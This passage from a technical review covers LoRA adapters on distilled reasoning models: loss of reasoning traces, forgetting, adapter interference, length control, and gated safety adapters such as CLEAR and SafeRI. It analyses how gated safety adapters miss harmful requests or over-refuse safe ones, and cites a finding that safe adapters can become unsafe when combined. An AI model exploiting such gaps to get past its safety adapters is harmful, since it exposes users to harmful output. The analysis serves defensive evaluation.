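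Training on traces looks better when measured by the accuracy of written answers. With λ = 0.1, which puts most of the weight on the trace, the adapters beat label-only training in all five groups of settings, by 0.3 to 1.3 points. Ashkboos and colleagues selected only runs that beat the original model on all tasks, which ruled these out because they scored 0.3 to 1.7 points lower than it on IFEval. The original model's IFEval score had a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs, so chance may have decided some of these selections.

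The same rule affects the finding that label-only training preserves general abilities. Only five settings from a search of 432 training runs passed it, so their good general scores partly reflect how the researchers chose them. They still show that an adapter can improve on this task without measurable forgetting. Most of the five used a low learning rate and a small α, which keep the update small.

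Two adapters were no better than one. With λ = 0.7, NLL worsened from 0.97 to 1.17 as the label adapter's share of the rank rose from 8 to 24. The shortest summaries, which averaged 110 tokens instead of 474, improved the probabilities. With the longest, which averaged 273 tokens, the accuracy of written answers fell to 71.4%, below the original model's. Ranking accuracy did not fall, so the model may have written answers in a form that the marking program couldn't read.

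Ashkboos and colleagues switched off Qwen3's thinking mode in every test, so their scores don't show whether the adapters damaged its reasoning.

### Losing the habit of reasoning

Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) tested this loss directly in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*. They trained adapters for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B on chemistry questions. Each training response contained an explanation and a final answer, but no separate chain of thought. They tested the models every 100 training steps on 256 questions each from chemistry, GSM8K and programming.

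A response had valid reasoning if its chain of thought was complete, contained text and could be separated from the answer. The researchers counted three kinds of failure: empty, missing and cut-off reasoning. They also calculated accuracy separately for responses with valid reasoning.

The separate figure helps to explain a fall in accuracy. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly when it reasons and 50% when it doesn't. If it always reasons, its accuracy is 80%. If it reasons on only 40% of questions, its accuracy is

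0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 50% = 62%

The overall score has dropped by 18 points, although the model reasons as well as before when it does reason. Twist and colleagues found this pattern in several cases, where ordinary fine-tuning quickly reduced the share of responses with valid reasoning but accuracy on those responses stayed high. That accuracy can be misleading, though, if the model keeps reasoning mainly on easier questions.

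A small change to the training loss preserved much of the model's reasoning in all the formats tested, without any traces from a teacher. When an example has no chain of thought, the training program may insert an empty one, and ordinary SFT then trains the model to close its thinking tags immediately. Twist and colleagues left the empty chain of thought out of the loss, a technique called masking. The model still learned from the answers but was not trained to skip its reasoning.

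The collapse can also depend on whether thinking mode is on. In *GRADE* (2026), a study of automatic grading for AI tutors, an adapted model scored 0.72 on one measure with thinking mode off and 0.22 with it on. In thinking mode, its chain of thought was empty, and it wrote out mathematical solutions instead of the required labels. Thinking mode had made little difference before adapter training. Augmented training data brought the score back to 0.72.

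Larger models may be affected too. *State-of-the-Art Arabic Language Modeling with Sparse MoE Fine-Tuning and Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2026) describes Arabic adapters for the full DeepSeek-R1 and reports that training on direct answers weakened the model's reasoning. The researchers therefore trained on answers that included reasoning.

Full traces can also do harm if they come from a model with a different style. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on answers to 80,000 programming questions, with GPT-OSS-120B as the teacher. The table shows which model wrote each part of the training answers, along with the resulting scores.

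| Chain of thought by | Final answer by | LiveCodeBench v5 | OJBench (programming) | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | No training | 55.1 | 18.8 | 60.2 |
| Teacher | Teacher | 41.3 | 8.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Teacher | 35.3 | 14.0 | 60.4 |
| Teacher | Qwen3-8B | 47.9 | 12.5 | 54.3 |
| Both in turn | Qwen3-8B | 62.9 | 25.4 | 59.3 |

In the last row, the teacher generated the parts that solve the problem and Qwen3-8B generated the connecting phrases, such as "Okay, let's see". Two small classifiers determined where each model should stop. Only this mixture improved both programming scores, which supports the idea behind ThinkSafe that training on unfamiliar text causes unnecessary changes to a model. The experiment compares training data, not adapters, but anyone who trains an adapter on a reasoning model has to make the same choice of data.

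### Does a low rank limit forgetting?

Many researchers use LoRA because they expect it to limit forgetting. This expectation comes from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman and colleagues, 2024), which compared LoRA with full fine-tuning and found that the rank controls the trade-off between learning and forgetting. *VeriThinker* (2025) gives the same reason for using LoRA to train three R1-Distill models to check solutions, with adapters of rank 128 and 256.

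Bansal and Sanghavi's results for OLMo-1B, trained on mathematics problems, partly support the claim.

| OLMo-1B | General abilities, average | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.5 | 1.6 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 27.7 | 13.0 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 28.0 | 17.7 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 28.2 | 20.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 23.6 | 29.5 |

Every adapter learned less and forgot less than full fine-tuning. Among the adapters, however, those with a higher rank learned more and forgot slightly less, so increasing the rank involved no trade-off between the two. The learning rate could also explain the difference from full fine-tuning. The paper gives a single peak rate of 0.000005, which may be too low for adapters, and too low a rate would reduce both learning and forgetting at any rank.

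Their R1-Distill results contradict the claim. The rank-256 adapter learned slightly less medicine than full fine-tuning and scored lower on three of the four other tests. A low learning rate can't easily explain that, because it should have reduced forgetting too.

*Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) reports the same pattern in a Qwen2.5 model trained on Brazilian clinical guidelines. With the smaller of two training sets, LoRA scored lower than full fine-tuning on both medical tests (67.2 against 69.6, and 65.2 against 66.3). It also lost an average of 6.0 points on five general benchmarks, against 1.9 for full fine-tuning. Instruction following fell most, by 11.1 points on IFEval, or 14.1 with the larger training set.

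The paper's explanation draws on earlier research, which found that LoRA adds large new directions to the weights, almost at right angles to the existing ones, and that these disrupt unrelated tasks. For refusal adapters, however, Xue and Mirzasoleiman, and Mou and colleagues, had argued that an update at right angles to the original weights should spare other abilities. Both results are possible because the effect on another task depends on the size of Ax for that task's inputs, which the angle between the update and the original weights doesn't determine.

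LoRA doesn't always learn less than full fine-tuning. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct reasoned at least as well after training with rank-64 adapters as it did after full fine-tuning. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) treats forgetting as a problem even at rank 16 and adds a penalty to the training loss to reduce it.

A low rank by itself is therefore poor protection for the model's other abilities. Someone training a specialist adapter has better reason to rely on small updates, suitable training data and regular tests of those abilities.

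### The MERL bound

Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, tried to explain mathematically why a low rank might keep a model close to its original behaviour. Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories (MERL) published the study. It measures the change in a model's outputs by KL divergence and proves an upper limit for a network with one layer:

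KL ≤ μe^μ, where μ = √(rk) (‖B₀‖‖ΔA‖ + ‖A₀‖‖ΔB‖)

Here r is the rank, k is the number of inputs, A₀ and B₀ are the adapter's starting matrices, and ΔA and ΔB are their changes during training. ‖·‖ is a matrix's largest singular value. The √r appears because the total size of a rank-r matrix is at most √r times its largest singular value, and the √k comes from the typical length of an input. The formula ignores smaller terms that matter once the model has moved far from its starting point.

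The proof then limits μ using only quantities known before training:

μ ≤ C(2√r + √d + √k)², where C = η√k Gt(1 + η√k G)^t

In this formula, d is the number of outputs, η is the learning rate, t is the number of training steps and G is a limit on the gradient.

Rank has little influence on this second limit. For a matrix with 1,536 inputs and outputs, raising the rank from 4 to 128 makes the squared term only 1.5 times as large. The limit is also far too loose to be useful. With a learning rate of 0.000005, 300 steps and G = 1, it allows μ to exceed 400, which puts the bound on the divergence above 10¹⁸⁰.

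The proof also assumes that A and B both start with random numbers, whereas B normally starts at zero. It omits the scaling factor α/r. Rottman and colleagues present the result as an intuition about real models rather than a numerical prediction.

They trained Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B chat models with GRPO on GSM8K, at ranks from 4 to 128. Divergence from the original model rose with rank in all three, and was about ten times as large at rank 64 and above as at rank 16 and below. On Gemma, a rank-16 adapter diverged about a tenth as much as full fine-tuning.

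GRPO often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. Without this penalty, Gemma's reward fell to zero under full fine-tuning but hardly changed with a rank-16 adapter. A low rank can therefore make RL more stable, at least in short runs. Each setting had only one run of 300 steps, and none of the models was a distilled reasoning model.

Greater divergence did not cause visible forgetting. Without the penalty, Qwen's GPQA score was 35.4 at rank 4, 30.3 at rank 16 and 32.8 at rank 128, with no clear trend. A model can diverge far from its original outputs on school mathematics and still keep its other knowledge, so measuring this divergence can't replace testing other abilities.

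### Does the reasoning still determine the answer?

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects how the model reaches its answer. An adapter could leave a model writing plausible reasoning that no longer affects its answer. Twist and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning affected faithfulness, but they measured only whether a chain of thought was present and complete. No one seems to have published a direct test of faithfulness after adapter training on an R1-Distill model.

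In such a test, a researcher could cut a chain of thought short or insert an error, make the model give its final answer from the altered text, and check whether the answer changes accordingly. Repeating this with the adapter on and off, using the same questions and altered texts, would show whether the adapter makes the answer depend less on the reasoning. Questions the model can answer correctly without reasoning should be counted separately, because a medical adapter may have taught it those answers directly.

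MedReason would be a good place to start. MedReason built its reasoning from questions whose answers were already known, so a model trained on it may learn to justify an answer instead of working one out.

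## Running several adapters and scaling them

A user may have one adapter that improves R1-Distill's mathematics and another that makes it refuse harmful requests. With both attached, each adapted matrix becomes

W + s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂

where s₁ and s₂ are the scaling factors. The user can change these factors after training, for example to run one adapter at half strength. Some systems set the strength automatically, from an estimate of how risky the request is.

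### When two adapters interfere

Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Unraveling LoRA Interference*, follow an input x₁ from the first adapter's task through the combined matrix. With the scaling factors included, the output is

(W + s₁B₁A₁)x₁ + s₂B₂A₂x₁

The first term is what the model would produce with the first adapter alone. The second term is what the other adapter adds, and it is zero if A₂x₁ is zero. Two adapters therefore interfere little with each other when each has little effect on the other's inputs.

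Suppose an input is represented by two numbers, the first high for mathematics and the second high for harmful requests. Both scaling factors are 1. The mathematics adapter has A₁ = (1, 0) and B₁ = (1, 0), and the refusal adapter has B₂ = (0, 1). The table shows what each adapter adds to the output for two choices of A₂.

| Input | Mathematics adapter | Refusal adapter, A₂ = (0, 1) | Refusal adapter, A₂ = (0.5, 1) |
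|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problem, (4, 0) | (4, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Harmful request, (0, 3) | (0, 0) | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |

Both refusal adapters have the same effect on the harmful request, so testing only harmful requests would not distinguish them. But the second version also pushes the model towards refusing the mathematics problem. Comparing the adapters' weights would not reveal this either, because the mathematics and refusal updates are at right angles in both versions, as B₁ and B₂ are at right angles.

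Adapters can also interfere with each other indirectly. The first adapter changes the activations that reach later layers, so the second adapter receives inputs there that did not occur in its training.

Zhang and Zhou combined eight adapters, each trained on a different language-understanding task. On RoBERTa-large, an older and much smaller model than R1-Distill, the average score fell from 88.1 with separate adapters to 70.0 with a weighted sum of all eight. On T5-large it fell from 86.4 to 53.0. Combining adapters could also hurt R1-Distill, but these figures can't be used to predict by how much, because two adapters would probably disturb each other less than eight and neither model tested writes long chains of thought.

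Their remedy, OSRM, sets the starting rows of A₂ before training. It runs sample texts from the other tasks through the model, finds the directions in which their activations are smallest, and uses those as the rows. The combined score rose to 76.6 on RoBERTa-large but only to 55.8 on T5-large. The method can't remove interference completely, because the activations of real texts usually have some component in every direction.

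### Choosing, adding or merging

There are three ways to use several adapters with one model:

- **Choose one per request.** The adapters never take part in the same computation, so they can't interfere. Each answer gets only one adapter's skill.
- **Add several at run time.** Every answer gets all the active adapters, and the user can change s₁ and s₂ from one request to the next.
- **Merge several permanently.** The outputs are the same as with addition, apart from rounding, but the strengths are then fixed.

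A user can also combine two adapters into one file before loading it, and the method matters. Placing B₁ and B₂ side by side and stacking A₁ on A₂ gives exactly B₁A₁ + B₂A₂, at the cost of a higher rank. Ranks 16 and 32 become 48. Adding the matrices first keeps the rank low but produces two extra terms:

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

In the example above, even the well-behaved refusal adapter with A₂ = (0, 1) now changes the output for the mathematics problem from (4, 0) to (4, 4), because the term B₂A₁ uses the mathematics component of the input to add to the refusal component of the output.

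In *LoRI*, Zhang, You and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce interference by giving each adapter a fixed random A and, in the sparsest version, training at most a tenth of the entries in B. Random directions in a large space are nearly at right angles, so the updates are too. According to *NeuroLoRA* (2026), this guarantee weakens at practical ranks such as 32. It also doesn't make A₂x₁ zero. A random A₂ responds about as strongly to another task's inputs as to its own, so B₂ has to separate them.

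On Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, LoRI adapters for language, mathematics, code and safety, combined side by side, performed nearly as well as separate ordinary adapters. But the LoRI paper warns that adding a safety adapter to a task adapter may not be enough where safety matters most. It recommends training a single adapter on safety data and then on the task.

Zou (2026), in *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces*, combined two medical adapters on Qwen3-14B, one trained on raw text and the other on instructions, with weights that always added up to 1. As the raw-text adapter's share grew, the model wrote more reasoning markers, even when the prompt forbade them. Zou attributes this to interference between the adapters, but raising one weight also lowered the other, so the instruction adapter may have become too weak to suppress the markers. The reported 3- to 15-fold increase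 compares the raw-text adapter alone with the instruction adapter alone, so it doesn't measure the effect of mixing them. Zou also acknowledges that the medical data may contain reasoning markers.

### Scaling as a control

Multiplying an adapter's update by a number g gives the weights W + gsBA. Setting g = 0 gives the starting model, and g = 1 applies the adapter as trained. Values between 0 and 1 weaken the adapter, and values above 1 strengthen it. The vector the adapter adds for a given input grows in proportion to g, but the model's behaviour may change slowly at first and then suddenly. Ordinary training only optimises the result at g = 1, so any other setting needs to be tested separately.

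*Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation* (2026) uses the same control on whole models. It trains a reasoning model on instruction data, then blends the result with the original weights, giving the new weights the largest share that still preserves reasoning behaviour. The equivalent for an adapter is choosing the largest g that preserves this behaviour.

### CoT-Valve: shorter or longer reasoning

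*CoT-Valve* (Ma, Wan and colleagues, 2025) scales an adapter to control the length of the chain of thought. It trains the adapter on short correct solutions, so raising g shortens the reasoning. When g is above 1, the chains can become shorter than any in the training data.

The method can also produce its own training data. The researchers take an ordinary model and its reasoning version, such as Llama-3.1-8B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and blend their weights in different proportions. The blends solve the same problems at different lengths, and the researchers keep only the correct solutions. This dataset, MixChain, supports two improvements:

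- **CoT-Valve++** trains the adapter at many strengths instead of one. The longest solution to a problem gets strength 0, the shortest gets 1, and the others fall between. If the solutions have 200, 300 and 600 tokens, the middle one gets 1 − (300 − 200)/(600 − 200) = 0.75.
- **CoT-Valve+P** trains on long solutions first and moves to shorter ones in later passes.

The table shows results for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba. The token counts are averages per answer.

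| Model | Version | GSM8K (%) | Tokens | AIME 2024, correct of 30 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Original | 95.1 | 741 | 14 | 6,827 |
| | CoT-Valve | 94.0 | 353 | 14 | 5,975 |
| | CoT-Valve+P | 94.9 | 226 | 13 | 4,630 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Original | 87.1 | 1,637 | 14 | 12,360 |
| | CoT-Valve | 87.3 | 1,315 | 6 | 7,411 |
| | CoT-Valve+P | 84.0 | 755 | 11 | 9,039 |

On easy problems, both models could reason much more briefly with little loss of accuracy. On AIME, R1-Distill lost more. The basic adapter cut its reasoning by 40%, but the model lost eight of its 14 correct answers, which chance would not easily explain. With CoT-Valve+P it lost three, which could be chance, particularly with one answer per problem.

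QwQ's AIME result may look better than it should because Ma and colleagues limited its answers to 8,192 tokens. The original model's answers averaged 6,827 tokens, so the limit probably cut off some of its longer attempts and favoured shorter reasoning. R1-Distill had a limit of about 30,000 tokens.

Scaling the adapter produced shorter answers than prompt instructions could. A model told to use fewer than 20 tokens might still write more than 350. With the scaled adapter, QwQ's GSM8K answers averaged 134 tokens, though accuracy fell to 87.5%.

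The control also works on an adapter that adds reasoning to an ordinary model. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 52.7% on GSM8K with 759 tokens after ordinary training on QwQ's solutions, and 55.5% with 267 tokens under CoT-Valve. The second score is the best of several settings, so luck may explain part of the gain in accuracy, but not the shorter answers.

*AutoL2S* (2025) describes another team's version of the method, with strengths of 0.8 and 0.6 on Qwen2.5 chat models. The main results for R1-Distill give single points rather than a range of strengths for one adapter, so they show that an adapter can shorten the model's reasoning but not how smoothly the length changes with g.

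### CLEAR: a risk score sets the strength

Xue and Mirzasoleiman's refusal adapters are always on, so they affect every request. *CLEAR* (2026) instead sets the strength of a safety adapter separately for each prompt:

1. Run the prompt through the model with the safety adapter off.
2. Average the activations from three middle and later layers, and pass them to a small network called the gate. The gate returns a score g between 0 and 1.
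3. Run the prompt again with W + gΔW in place of W in the query and value projections, where ΔW is the safety adapter's update.
4. Keep the same g for every token of the answer.

The gate and the adapter train together on about 262,000 WildJailbreak prompts, roughly half of them harmful. The gate learns to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, including harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. An extra penalty applies when a harmful prompt does not outscore a harmless one by a set margin. The rank-8 adapter learns only from safe responses to harmful prompts.

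The table gives percentages. The columns for refused prompts come from XSTest, which contains unsafe prompts as well as harmless ones.

| Model | Safety adapter | Harmful, HarmBench | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | None | 32.3 | 88.5 | 2.8 | 75.1 | 66.8 |
| | Always on | 0.0 | 82.5 | 6.4 | 66.7 | 64.2 |
| | CLEAR | 0.5 | 92.5 | 4.8 | 73.5 | 63.6 |
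| Gemma-2-2B-IT | None | 9.5 | 48.5 | 4.8 | 46.5 | 56.7 |
| | Always on | 1.0 | 88.5 | 4.4 | 38.2 | 54.5 |
| | CLEAR | 0.0 | 96.0 | 9.6 | 41.6 | 55.4 |

On Llama, CLEAR's gate removed almost all harmful responses and kept most of the mathematical ability that an always-on adapter lost. On Gemma, it recovered less than half of the lost ability and refused twice as many safe prompts as the always-on adapter.

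These losses show that the gate was not fully closed on ordinary questions, because at g = 0 the model would give exactly the same answers as the original. Llama's MMLU score fell slightly more with the gate than with the adapter always on.

The gate also gave harmful and harmless prompts similar scores. On average, harmful prompts scored only 0.24 higher on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.09 higher on the 0.5B version. Yet the 7B model kept its GSM8K and MMLU scores while its harmful rate on HarmBench fell from 29% to 2%. The gate may explain only part of this benefit. The adapter itself may have less effect on harmless prompts, or mathematics questions may get much lower gate scores than the harmless prompts in this comparison.

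### Disentangled Safety Adapters and SafeRI

Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, leave the main model's computation untouched. A separate safety module reads the model's activations and produces its own scores for the next token. The system then blends the two sets of scores:

λ × (main model's scores) + (1 − λ) × (safety module's scores)

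A small classifier uses the same activations to classify the prompt as safe or unsafe. If the prompt is safe, λ is 1 and the main model answers alone. Otherwise, λ drops to a lower value, which was 0 in the main comparison. The main model needs only one pass over the prompt because nothing changes its activations. The safety module can be a copy of the model's last two layers with a LoRA adapter, or a small side network.

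In tests on Zephyr-7B, a chat model without explicit safety training, an ordinary LoRA adapter raised the JailbreakBench safety score from 15 to 66 but lowered the MMLU score from 51.2 to 46.0. With the classifier and the side network, JailbreakBench reached 74 and MMLU fell only to 48.7. With the copied layers, MMLU stayed higher, at 50.2, but JailbreakBench reached only 55. The remaining MMLU losses must come from false alarms, since the model's answers change only when the classifier marks a question as unsafe.

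In *SafeRI* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a small classifier estimates at each step of generation, from the last layer's activations, whether the answer is about to become unsafe. If the estimate exceeds 0.8, the safety adapter switches on for the next eight tokens. Each new estimate above 0.8 restarts the count.

Each of the adapter's training examples starts with a partial answer that is about to turn harmful, followed by a sentence such as "I should stop here" and a safe continuation. The loss covers only that sentence and the continuation, so the adapter learns to switch to a safe response partway through an answer.

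The table compares the three methods. Its last two rows give the points lost on tests of ordinary ability, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct for CLEAR, the side network for Disentangled Safety Adapters, and Qwen3.5-9B for SafeRI.

| | CLEAR | Disentangled Safety Adapters | SafeRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of decision | Once, from the prompt | Once, from the prompt | At every token |
| Effect of the score | Sets adapter strength from 0 to 1 | Switches the safety module on or off | Switches the adapter on for eight tokens |
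| Models tested | Chat models up to 8B | Zephyr-7B | Vision-language models, 2B to 11B |
| Loss with an always-on adapter | 8.3 (GSM8K) | 5.2 (MMLU) | 7.4 (average of three tests) |
| Loss with the risk score | 1.6 | 2.5 | 0.2 |

SafeRI had the smallest loss, but its starting model was already fairly safe. On Qwen3.5-9B, the average across five safety tests rose from 86.6 to 88.9, compared with 89.4 for the always-on adapter. The average for ordinary ability also combines gains and losses. On the 2B model, one test score rose by nine points and another fell by almost five. Because the model always chose the most probable token, a closed gate should have left every answer unchanged.

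In SafeRI's formulas, each step is a new pass over the whole text. If a program instead reused the KV cache from earlier steps, the model would not return exactly to its original behaviour when the adapter switches off.

### When the score is wrong

If a harmful request scores too low, the model responds almost as if it had no safety adapter, so misses matter more on R1-Distill than on the chat models in these experiments. Suppose a gate misses 10% of harmful requests, and the missed requests are typical. A chat model that complies with 5% of harmful requests without the adapter would then give harmful answers to about 0.5% of them with the gated adapter. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which gave unsafe responses to 53% of StrongREJECT requests, would give them to about 5%.

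If a harmless request scores too high, the gate applies the safety adapter to it. CLEAR never trains its adapter on harmless requests, a weakness it shares with DirectRefusal, so only the gate keeps the adapter from affecting them.

A mistake in CLEAR or Disentangled Safety Adapters lasts for the whole answer. SafeRI can catch a harmful answer later, or switch off after a false alarm, but it can't withdraw text the model has already written. Its results also depend on the threshold. Qwen3.5-9B's average score on five safety and ability tests rose 1.5 points with a threshold of 0.8 but fell 0.5 points with a threshold of 0.7 or 0.5.

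Of the methods described here, only CoT-Valve has results on a distilled reasoning model. A chain of thought could make risk scores harder to use. A prompt-level gate has the advantage of acting before the model's reasoning leads it to comply. A token-level gate also scores the reasoning, but R1-Distill models often reach a safe answer after unsafe reasoning, so it might interrupt many responses that would have ended safely. It would need training on complete chains of thought, with separate scores for the reasoning and the final answer.

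### Reasoning and safety adapters on one model

No one seems to have published a test of a reasoning adapter and a safety adapter running together on one distilled model. The closest work is *ReasonAny* (2026), which merges whole models. It trains Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 chat models on safety data with LoRA, then combines them with R1-Distill models from 7B to 32B. The reasoning comes from distillation, which changed all the weights, so the results can't show how two adapters interact.

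*Colluding LoRA* (2026) reports that adapters that seemed safe individually proved unsafe when combined, so the combination itself needs testing.

For R1-Distill, this means comparing the model with no adapter, with the reasoning adapter, with the safety adapter, and with both. All four versions need the same tests on mathematics problems, harmful requests and harmless requests, with the adapters at the strengths the user plans to run. If the pair does worse than either adapter alone, measuring A₂x on mathematics problems and A₁x on harmful requests would show which adapter responds to the other's inputs. Lowering that adapter's strength may help, but the tests need to be repeated for every new pair of strengths.
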